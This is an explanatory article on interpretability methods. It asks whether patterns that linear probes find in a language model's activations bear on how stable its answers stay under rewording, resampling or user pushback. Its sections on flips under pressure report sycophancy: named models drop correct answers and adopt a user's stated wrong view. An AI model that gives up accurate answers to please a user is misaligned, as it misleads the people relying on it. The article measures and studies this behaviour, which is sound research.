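# Whether internal patterns found by probes matter to the stability of a language model's outputs

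## What the test is meant to show

A large language model computes each next word through many intermediate steps, and anyone with access to the model can record the numbers those steps produce. Researchers use probing to find out what information these numbers carry. They run many sentences through the model, label each sentence for some property (such as whether its subject is plural or whether it is true), and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the recorded numbers alone. Belinkov (2022) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, after researchers had applied it to a wide variety of models and properties and several studies had exposed weaknesses in it.

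One of those weaknesses is still unresolved. A successful probe shows that an outside observer can read the property from the model's internals, but the model may not use it.

A next step is to compare the probe's pattern with something the model does. One option is output stability, the degree to which a model keeps its answer when someone rewords the question, asks it again or challenges the reply. Suppose the pattern is strong on questions where the answer holds and weak on those where it changes. Whether this shows that the pattern matters to the answer's stability depends on what "matters" means and on what else could explain the correlation.

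### A probe on a single question

Take the prompt "The city of Marseille is in France. True or false?" The model splits it into tokens, pieces of text about a word long or shorter, and keeps one vector of numbers for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads them and adds its own result, which Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write as

$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}$$

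where $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the output of layer $\ell$. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$ (leaving aside a rescaling step). The product contains one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. If "True" has a higher logit than "False", the model's likelier answer is "True".

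Token position matters because these models process text from left to right. The vector at "Marseille" contains no information from "France", which comes later. Researchers often probe at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question but has not yet generated any of the answer.

Real activations have thousands of entries. Pretend this one has three, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$. A linear probe is a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, which training has fixed on labelled statements while the model stayed frozen. With $w = (1, 0.5, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the score is

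$$s = w \cdot h + b = 2 - 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

The pattern is the direction $w$. The probe classifies a statement as true when its score is positive, and the usual logistic formula converts a score of 0.5 to a probability of 62%. Activations with a score of exactly zero form the probe's decision boundary, and an activation with a score of 0.5 lies $0.5 / \lVert w \rVert = 0.5/1.5$, or about 0.33, from it.

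Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes work because the model's own parts read the residual stream largely through linear maps, so any feature passed on that way must lie in the same subspace across contexts. For example, "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" share a direction with the word "France". They also trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. The model solved about 95% of validation problems, while a linear probe on the same activations was right on only about 20%. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the information is missing.

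### Three claims in one phrase

Researchers often call a pattern like $w$ "behaviourally relevant". The phrase covers three different claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the pattern is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can read the property from activations on new data and score above suitable baselines, such as control tasks, which measure what the probe could learn by itself. Meeting this standard does not establish what the score measures. Ayal Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) demonstrates this with two scores, $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + 0.5N$, where $T$ is 1 for the property of interest and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is some other attribute, also 0 or 1. On $s_2$, every case with the property scores at least 1, and every case without it scores at most 0.5. Both scores therefore rank all positive cases above all negative ones and have a perfect AUROC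 of 1 (the chance that a random positive case outranks a random negative one), even though $s_2$ also changes with $N$.

A high decoding score also does not measure how much a property contributes to a model's activations. In *wav2vec2-base*, a speech model, probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that these figures show both properties are available in the activations, but are not on a common scale for comparing how much each contributes.

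A pattern is *predictive* when it is associated with what the model does, on cases that weren't used to find the association. For the Marseille prompt, this would mean that the probe's score helps to forecast whether the model still answers "True" to "Marseille is a French city". "Behaviourally relevant" sometimes means only something like this. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* (Singer, Karapetian and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for information in a brain region whose strength is associated with people's response times, and says explicitly that the term implies no causal relationship.

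The strongest claim is that the pattern is *functionally relevant*, meaning the model uses it, so changing it changes the output in the expected way. Testing this requires intervening on the model's activations. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model generates text. Ablation removes a direction or component from them. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another, for instance putting the vector from a prompt about Milan into a run on a prompt about Marseille.

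The toy numbers show what to watch during such a test. Ablating the probe's direction means subtracting from $h$ its component along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Now $w \cdot h' = 0$, so the probe's score falls to $b = -0.5$ and its classification switches from true to false. The arithmetic guarantees this switch in any model, so only a change in the model's own answer is evidence that the model uses the pattern the probe found.

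Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that align with a probe for truth to those the model's answer is sensitive to. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, and instructed it to answer incorrectly. They analyzed the probe with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False margin was to each. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. The researchers then ablated sets of features $S$, replacing $h$ with $h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$.

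Features that ranked high on both rankings changed the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the size of the set. Features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and random features changed 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than the shared ones did. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, at 12% against 9%, so the separation is less clear than it first appears. Still, a feature's alignment with a working probe was a poor guide to whether the model used it.

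Models also differ in how much they use the information that a probe can decode. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared four models on relations such as a place and the region that contains it. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both decoding and causal control. In Qwen3 14B, the relation could often be decoded reasonably well, but the same directions had only weak control over the model's word predictions.

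The claims also cannot be ranked so that each stronger one implies the weaker ones. If every answer depends on a pattern that has the same strength on every question, the pattern is functionally relevant but predicts nothing, because its strength never varies.

### The same dispute about brains

This argument began in neuroscience, where researchers train linear classifiers on brain recordings. For years many of them treated a classifier's success as evidence about what the brain represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, called that inference the decoder's dictum and argued that it is false, because linear classifiers use any difference between conditions, including differences the brain never uses. In one study they cite, a classifier identified the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and with only 65% from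 V5/MT+, even though V5/MT+ is the area that specialises in motion.

Linking the classifier to behaviour seems to solve this problem, and the stability test is based directly on the best-known way of doing so. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics*, started from signal detection theory, in which evidence close to an observer's decision boundary is ambiguous and so takes longer to act on. If the brain uses the same activity as the classifier, distance from the classifier's boundary should predict reaction time. In one experiment, the classifier separated animate from inanimate objects using brain scans of people viewing 92 pictures. Other people then sorted the pictures into the same two categories as fast as they could. As predicted, they responded faster to pictures further from the boundary, although most of the effect came from the animate pictures.

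This is better evidence than decoding accuracy, because nobody trained the classifier on reaction times. Ritchie and colleagues nonetheless held that predicting behaviour is not enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information. A brain region can carry information that reliably correlates with the information the brain uses, even if nothing reads it out from that region. They found results like the distance effect more promising, because a psychological model explains why the structure of the activity should produce the behaviour, but they did not think these results settled the question. Failing to find an effect is not decisive either, because, as Ritchie and Carlson note, the brain may use the information in a way that distance from a straight boundary does not capture.

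Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applied the distinction to language models with three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

A probe can show that the information criterion is met. If $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and $L$ is the probe's expected loss on new cases, the activations carry at least $H(Z) - L$ of information about the property. For evenly split true and false statements, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.3 bits means the activations carry at least 0.7 bits.

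Showing that the model uses the information is harder, because nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Harding treats every successful and plausible probe as a stand-in for those layers. An intervention has to make the predictions of all these probes less certain while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model then does worse at the task, it was using the information. Leaving the rest of the activation unchanged is difficult, because one vector carries many properties and removing one can easily damage another.

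Other philosophers dispute parts of this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the account less general, and neither that paper nor *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) uses the misrepresentation criterion. The tie to a task is an advantage for a claim about stability, since that claim is about one behaviour. Misrepresentation also matters here, because a model's wrong answer can be stable, and a pattern that helps keep it stable is relevant to the claim.

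### Why stability, and what it misses

Stability plays the role that reaction time plays in the brain experiments. It can be measured from behaviour alone, by asking a question in ten wordings and counting how often the answer stays the same. It can also differ from the label the probe was trained to predict. If a probe is trained to predict the model's answer, we learn little when it does so, because training was meant to produce that correlation. A truth probe is not trained on whether answers stay the same under rewording, so if its score predicts this, the correlation needs an explanation.

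Stability also varies among questions that get the same answer. The model may answer "True" to both a question about Marseille and one about a small town, but keep the first answer in all ten wordings and the second in only six. A pattern that tracks this difference must contain information beyond the answer itself.

Stability is only one kind of behaviour, and a pattern can affect a model's answers without affecting how stable they are. Suppose a pattern determines the model's answers to 200 questions. The model answers "True" to the 100 questions where the pattern points one way and "False" to the 100 where it points the other. In each group, 90 answers stay the same when the question is reworded. The pattern's direction then has no correlation with stability, so a researcher who tested only for stability would discard the pattern, even though reversing it would reverse every answer.

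The reaction-time work has the same limit. *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization* notes that its method covers only response times, and that other neural representations may go with accuracy or similarity judgements. Singer and colleagues found that the link also depends on the task. They related scans of people viewing 60 photographs to response times from other participants. Sorting the scenes as natural or man-made involved largely different parts of the visual system from sorting them into finer categories such as beach or bedroom. When the task was to report the colour of a small cross on top of the photograph, the correlations ran in the opposite direction from those for the natural/man-made task. A claim that a pattern is linked to stability should therefore specify the kind of change, because a pattern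 that goes with stable answers under rewording may be unrelated to whether a model keeps its answer when challenged.

### Four explanations of a correlation

If answers stay the same more often when the pattern is strong, at least four things could cause this correlation, and more than one can contribute to it in the same data.

The pattern may help to produce the stability. Perhaps later layers use a strong "true" signal to raise the logit for "True" so far above the alternatives that rewording the question cannot change the answer. This explanation can be tested by weakening the pattern and leaving everything else alone, which should make answers to the same questions easier to change. Tiwari and colleagues came close to this test with their ablations, but they recorded whether an answer changed under one prompt, not whether it became less stable across several.

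A third factor, most obviously the difficulty of the question, may produce both the pattern and the stable answers. For example, the pattern might be present in 80 of 100 easy questions and 20 of 100 hard ones, while the model keeps its answer on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, whether or not the pattern is present.

| Questions | Answer kept, pattern present | Answer kept, pattern absent |
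|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

The bottom row has a gap of 24 percentage points, even though deleting the pattern from the model would not change any figure in the table. The gap comes entirely from the mix of questions, since 80% of those with the pattern are easy, against 20% of those without it. Multiplying that difference of 0.6 by the 0.4 difference in stability between easy and hard questions gives 0.24. The pattern still predicts stability with an AUROC of 0.64, well above guessing, and would do about as well on new questions with the same mix. Comparing easy questions only with other easy ones reveals the problem, but this requires a measure of difficulty. Statistical controls extend that comparison to factors that do not divide into two groups.

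A probe can itself pick up a third factor during training. Klein trained probes to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, using data in which 90% of surgeons were men and 90% of nurses were women. Many of the probes were near-perfect and statistically equivalent in accuracy. But in one of the two models, changing only a biography's gendered words and first name moved their scores by 9 to 42% of the average distance between surgeons and nurses. This systematic shift mostly disappeared when gender was balanced across the professions in the training data. A truth probe could likewise partly measure familiarity if the true statements in its training set were also the more familiar ones, and familiar questions may well get steadier answers.

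The pattern may also be the finished answer, read early. The margin between the two possible answers is the difference between their logits, and each logit is a weighted sum of the last activation. Writing $u_{\text{True}}$ and $u_{\text{False}}$ for the matching rows of $W_U$,

$$M = (u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}}) \cdot r^{(L)}$$

This has exactly the form of a linear probe, so at the last layer some direction always predicts the answer perfectly, and an ordinary probe can end up close to it. That direction will also predict stability. If rewording typically shifts the margin by about 1 in either direction, an answer with a margin of 4 will survive, but one with a margin of 0.2 often will not. However, the margin can be computed from the output probabilities without a probe. Earlier layers can also predict the answer. In the setting that Tiwari and colleagues adopted, earlier work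 had found that the coming answer could be linearly decoded before the model wrote anything, best at around layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

It helps to test whether the pattern improves a prediction of stability that already uses the output probabilities. Intervention does not settle this case, because pushing the activation along the answer's own direction is bound to change the answer. A similar problem arises in studying the brain. Ritchie and Carlson suggest that the same neural component may sometimes contain both the representation of a stimulus and the variable that decides the response, which would make it hard to separate an input to the decision from the decision itself.

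Finally, the two measures may be correlated because of how the researcher constructed them. Suppose a researcher asks each question in ten wordings, defines the pattern as the similarity of the ten activations, and defines stability as the agreement among the ten answers. If the wordings of some questions differ only by a comma, those questions will have nearly identical activations and nearly identical answers. Matching questions for difficulty will not remove the resulting correlation, because it comes from the choice of wordings. The researcher can remove it by measuring the pattern on one set of wordings and stability on another, independently written set. The experiment with 92 pictures avoided this problem because the brain scans and the reaction times came from different people.

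## Choose and measure output stability

The Marseille example tested stability by rewording the question. A researcher could also repeat the question word for word, change the prompt's layout, ask "Are you sure?" or argue for a different answer. An answer can be stable under one of these tests and unstable under another, and some tests produce flips (changes of answer) caused by the test's design rather than by the model.

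### Five kinds of change

Resampling repeats the same prompt to measure how widely a model's output probabilities spread over answers with different meanings. The answers can differ because a language model usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

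Paraphrasing rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. Researchers often pair it with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. This removes random sampling, so any change in the answer comes from the wording.

Changing a question's format or language measures how much the answer depends on features unrelated to the content, such as whether the options have letters or numbers. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates such variants, can translate a question into another language and back, which alters the wording more when the other language is distant. It also lists cases where spelling alone changed the answer, such as when "Which is a chemical change?" became "hWahc is a chemical change?"

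A bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", follows the model's answer and adds no new information. A persuasive argument gives reasons for a different answer. Because a good argument can justify changing an answer, a persuasive argument tests stability only if it supports something false. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven frontier models counterarguments and found large differences in how often they abandoned correct answers. These differences were not apparent from the models' accuracy.

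An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. If "True" and "False" are the only likely tokens, a model that samples its answer picks "True" with probability $1/(1+e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False". Suppose a question has a margin of 4 in its original wording and −3 in a paraphrase. Resampling gives "True" 98% of the time with the first wording and "False" 95% of the time with the second, so the answer looks stable under resampling but flips when the question is reworded. If another question has a margin of 0.2 in every wording, greedy decoding always answers "True", but resampling produces "False" 45% of the time.

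Challenges differ from both because the model processes its own earlier answer and the user's reaction as well as the question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared several kinds of pressure on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushback without content flipped 38.6% of eligible answers, compared with 32.8% for a stated wrong opinion. In Gemma-2-9B, the same pushback flipped only 0.8%, which left 12 usable examples, too few for the planned analysis of the model's internals.

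### Three measures

Paraphrase consistency is the share of rewordings that get the commonest answer. If $n_a$ of $k$ rewordings get answer $a$,

$$\text{PC@}k = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}$$

so four "True" and one "False" give 4/5, or 0.8. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define it this way and use greedy decoding. The lowest possible score depends on the question. With five rewordings it is 0.6 for a true/false question and 0.2 for an open one, so the two kinds of question need separate analysis.

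The measure also does not reflect how the remaining answers divide. Five rewordings score 0.6 whether their answers split 3-2 or 3-1-1. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports the chance that two randomly chosen rewordings get different answers, $1 - \sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the share of rewordings that get answer $a$. This chance is 0.48 for the first split and 0.56 for the second.

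Semantic entropy measures spread under resampling. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and sort them into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a cluster. A language model judges the implications. In the simplest version, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$,

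$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 give

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The score is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 when all share one meaning to about 2.30 when each has a different meaning. The main version weights answers by the model's own probabilities and performs similarly. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) later trained probes to predict the score from activations.

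The flip rate is the share of answers that change between two versions or turns of a question. It should be calculated separately for answers that were right at first and answers that were wrong, because opposite flips cancel out in the model's accuracy. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's original answer with the majority answer across rewordings. On 1,040 short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time. Rewording turned 11.3% of its right answers wrong and 7.2% of the others right. The model lost about 45 right answers and gained about 46, so its accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

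A single pooled rate of answer changes also depends on the mix of questions the model initially gets right and wrong. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) challenged Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by proposing a different answer. The model switched from a right answer to the proposed wrong one 43.5% of the time, and from a wrong answer to the proposed right one 77.8% of the time. At those rates, the pooled rate would be 50% on a test where the model starts out right 80% of the time, and 71% on one where it starts out right 20% of the time.

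### Stable answers can be empty or wrong

A model that answers "yes" to everything scores as perfectly stable, with a paraphrase consistency of 1, a semantic entropy of 0 and a flip rate of 0. Some weak models seem to do something similar in practice. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. Four of the weakest models, from three families, had the same accuracy as one another to two decimals on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%. They would get this result if they chose the same option number every time. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger ones (+0.79).

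Asking about opposites exposes a constant answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable, and computed

$$\beta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong?}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{acceptable?}) - 1$$

A consistent model has a $\beta$ of 0, and one that always says "yes" has a $\beta$ of 1. The frontier models tested had little bias before pushback, at most 6.6 percentage points on moral questions. Pushback then shifted the bias towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points. Part of the flip rate in a yes/no test can therefore come from a general drift towards the word "no".

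A stable answer can also be specific and false. Flouro and Chadwick asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to name the largest planet, wording the question ten different ways. Its answers varied, with a consistency of 0.2. After they removed about a third of its parameters, it answered "the largest planet is the sun" six times out of ten, which raised its consistency to 0.6.

Studies should therefore record correctness separately from stability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's answers to the rewordings disagreed for 23% of the questions it answered correctly in the original wording and 54% of the rest. A probe that only detects right answers would predict stability here. With GPT-3.5 on the short factual questions, disagreement was more common when the original answer was correct (79%) than when it was not (46%), probably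 because the model declined to answer more than half of the questions and often declined the rewordings too. The same probe would appear to predict instability in that case.

### Instability that the test creates

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the instability in earlier studies came from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and details such as whether options were labeled with letters or numbers. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid scoring method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options, regardless of what it would have written in reply. The alternative used a second language model to judge whether the written reply matched the correct answer in meaning. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy under rigid scoring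 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

This is good evidence that accuracy was stable, but individual answers were less stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions per benchmark in all 12 templates. Across the benchmarks, 73% of questions received the same verdict, right or wrong, in every template, but only 52% did on the hardest science benchmark. Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign of robustness, but more than a quarter of the questions were unstable even under human scoring, which matters for a probe study because it compares questions.

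Answer matching can separate answers that agree or merge answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service where the clustering separated answers with the exact date from answers with only the year. An even split between the two would score 0.69 nats, almost as much as the 7, 2, 1 split, although the answers don't contradict each other. Labelling answers only as right or wrong merges different wrong answers. If a model names five different wrong cities in response to five rewordings of a question, all five answers are labelled "wrong" and the consistency is 1.0, whereas comparing the cities themselves gives 0.2.

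A paraphrase may also change the question. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write rewordings, then discarded any that were too close to the original text or that either a language model or a separate classifier judged to differ in meaning. On about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with the meaning filter 92 to 98% of the time. The remaining errors matter most for measures that count any disagreement, and much less for the majority answer. If 5% of rewordings independently change the question, a set of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one of them ($1 - 0.95^8$).

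Rewordings that change a problem's meaning also account for a larger share of the measured instability in stable models. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to approve each rewording too, the share of maths problems on which GPT-4.1's original answer differed from the majority answer fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, it rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. The stricter set had somewhat fewer rewordings per problem, which may explain part of GPT-4.1's drop.

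Machine-written paraphrases can also be too easy a test. *Brittlebench* (2026) found them less harmful than other changes to the prompt, possibly because a language model standardises the wording as it rewrites.

### Flips under pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and researchers often measure it as the flip rate after pushback. Huang and Zhang examined what such a rate contains, with about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models. Each replay contained a question, an answer already given, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A matched control left out the pushback and kept everything else. The effect of line $\ell$ over $N$ questions is

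$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i\ell} - r_{i,\text{control}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the share of replays in which the answer to question $i$ changed. The subtraction is necessary because models sometimes change an answer merely on being asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so at a rate of up to 26% on long arithmetic problems.

Most of the replays used 240 short moral scenarios, which Huang and Zhang treated as having no known right answer. Some lines of pushback stated the opposite verdict, and others disputed the answer without stating one. Four models show how differently the two worked, in percentage points added to the flip rate:

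| Model | Opposing opinion | Bare dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Different wordings of the opinion ranked the models in much the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.82), as did different wordings of the dispute (0.88). The correlation between the opinion rankings and the dispute rankings was −0.01. It rose to between 0.34 and 0.65 when the models had to answer yes or no, though the higher figure was partly due to the drift towards "no".

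These rankings compare models, whereas a probe study usually compares questions within one model. At that level the two kinds of pressure had something in common. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict on each scenario 21 times. If a share $p$ of the samples gave one verdict, the scenario's closeness to the model's decision boundary is

$$u = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

The measure $u$ is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when they split evenly. Effects were about 40 points larger under an opposing opinion, and 37 points larger under a bare dispute, in scenarios with at least four dissenting samples out of 21 ($u \geq 0.38$) than in unanimous ones. Claude Sonnet 5's effect under the opinion was 92 points on its ten scenarios near the boundary. Unanimous scenarios still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most, because they made up 175 to 223 of the 240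 scenarios.

That concentration fits the margin explanation from the previous section. A probe that measures closeness to the boundary should therefore predict some flips under both kinds of pressure. Resampling also measures that closeness, and it doesn't require access to activations.

A flip can also improve an answer. On arithmetic problems, an opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, and most of its flips came in replies with written calculations. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually changed its answer without showing any work.

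Small differences in the prompt can change the result as much as the choice of model does. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, reported that objections cause more flips when they come before the model's answer than when they come after. But in the two mildest versions of the objection, only the early one named a specific alternative answer. In an audit of SycEval, Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also names one. In the original comparison, Qwen2.5-3B adopted the user's answer 31.4 points more often when the objection came early. Naming an answer accounted for +45.7 points of this gap and early timing for −14.3, so when both objections named an answer, the early one was weaker. The effect of timing reversed in this way in three of the five combinations of model and task they tested.

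The position of the formatting instruction also mattered. Moving the request for a one-letter reply from the pushback to the original question raised the flip rate by 19 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B on the same 36 questions, but the wording of the request also changed slightly. In a second test with identical wording, the move lowered the rate by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and had no detectable effect in Qwen3-4B.

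### Decisions to make before examining activations

With this many ways to measure stability, a researcher who already has the activations can easily end up choosing a measure that happens to correlate with them. Writing down how stability will be measured before collecting the activations prevents this.

The description of a change should include its exact wording and position in the prompt. Averaging over wordings is reasonable if they all make the same kind of change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) averages over 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that an expert disagrees, because more aggressive challenges produce more agreement. All 11 question the answer without naming an alternative. Adding an opposing opinion to that average would mix two effects that Huang and Zhang found to be nearly unrelated across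 models.

The scoring rule must specify whether two different wrong answers count as a flip and how to treat a refusal. People must also check the scoring on a sample that includes replies from every template.

The matched control for pushback is the same conversation without the pushback. Both conversations should start from the model's usual answer. When Huang and Zhang started from an answer that the model had given in only a minority of samples, most models tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. A paraphrase test that samples answers should also repeat the original wording as a control. If 10% of answers change on repeats and 15% change on paraphrases, rewording adds only 5 percentage points.

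The number of repeats limits what the test can detect. An answer that survives 80% of rewordings will survive five randomly chosen ones about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and so look perfectly stable. Even 21 identical answers are compatible with a 13% chance of a different one. Greedy decoding is a poor substitute for repeated sampling when testing answers under pressure. Gupta and colleagues, who drew 20 samples per question, point out that if a model changes its answer in 20% of samples, greedy decoding would show no flips because the model's most likely reply still gives the original answer.

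The last choice is the unit of analysis, which for a claim about stable and unstable questions is normally the question. Ten rewordings of 200 questions produce 2,000 answers, but answers to the same question resemble each other. If their correlation is $\rho$ and each question has $m$ answers, $n$ answers carry about as much information about an average rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

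independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 2,000 answers are worth about 364. Treating them as 2,000 separate cases would make the margin of error less than half its true size, and a chance correlation with the probe could then pass for a real one.

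## Train the probe and choose where to read

After scoring each question for stability, a researcher still needs a score for the pattern. They can train a probe on a property such as whether a statement is true, then apply it to the questions from the stability test, or they can train the probe to predict stability directly. Both methods follow the same procedure, much of which is meant to stop a probe from scoring well for reasons unrelated to the property.

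### Fit the probe

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements labeled "true" or "false" and records one activation per statement, always at the same layer and token position. The researcher trains the probe's weights on 600 statements (the training set), chooses settings such as the layer with another 200 (the validation set), and uses the last 200 (the test set) only once, at the end. Repeatedly using the test set causes what *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls test-set erosion, in which scores rise from one version of the analysis to the next because earlier test results guided the researcher's choices.

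An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. With only 600 training statements, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers limit this by penalising large weights. The usual probe minimises

$$J = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and $p_i$ is the probability of "true" according to the probe. The first part falls as the probe gives the correct labels a higher probability. The second part grows with the weights, so a larger $\alpha$ makes it harder for the probe to exploit quirks of individual statements.

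Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had the models reason step by step, took the activation at each token of the written reasoning, and patched it into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. The label was 1 if the model then answered correctly and 0 otherwise. Before training, they rescaled every entry of the activations to the same mean and spread, using training data only, so that the penalty would apply equally to all entries. On average, only 17% of Llama's activations were labeled 1, so they balanced the classes for training but tested on the natural mix. They split the questions into five parts, and for each part they chose $\alpha$ and trained the probe using only the other four. Over 25 tasks, the average AUROC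 was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

The weights of a good probe can point in a different direction from the difference between the class averages. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the property plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. Weights of $(1, -1)$ cancel the noise and recover the property exactly. But the difference between the class averages is $(1, 0)$, because the second entry doesn't depend on the property.

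Mehrafarin and Konstas corrected their probes' weights for this effect and obtained almost exactly the difference between the class averages. The original weights had a median cosine similarity to that difference of only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The original weights also depended more on which questions were in the training set than the difference between the averages did. Among the five versions of each probe, the least similar pair had a median similarity of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference between the averages. A researcher who plans to steer or ablate the pattern should therefore state which of these directions the claim is about.

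### Keep all versions of a question together

If a stability study has ten rewordings of each question, all ten need to go into the same part of the split. If a researcher instead assigns 80% of the individual rewordings to training at random, the chance that none of a test item's nine other rewordings is in the training set is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. A probe could then label almost every test question by matching it to a near-copy from training, without having found anything that stable questions have in common.

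*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two results that this mistake affected in its first version. The data were pairs of replies to the same request, and a person had preferred one reply in each pair. One probe used the difference between the two replies' activations, and each pair supplied two rows, the difference and its negative. The first version split the data by row, so the test set contained negatives of training rows, and accuracy was 84.5%. When both rows from each pair were kept in the same set, accuracy was 61.5%.

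Another probe classified each reply separately and was 21.75% accurate, far below the 50% expected from guessing. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. The two replies came from the same conversation but had opposite labels, so a probe that had learned to identify the conversation predicted the wrong label. After correction, accuracy was 54.9%. The paper's first version presented the low score as evidence about how the model encodes preference. In a stability study, rewordings of a question usually share a label, so the same mistake would make the probe look more accurate than it is.

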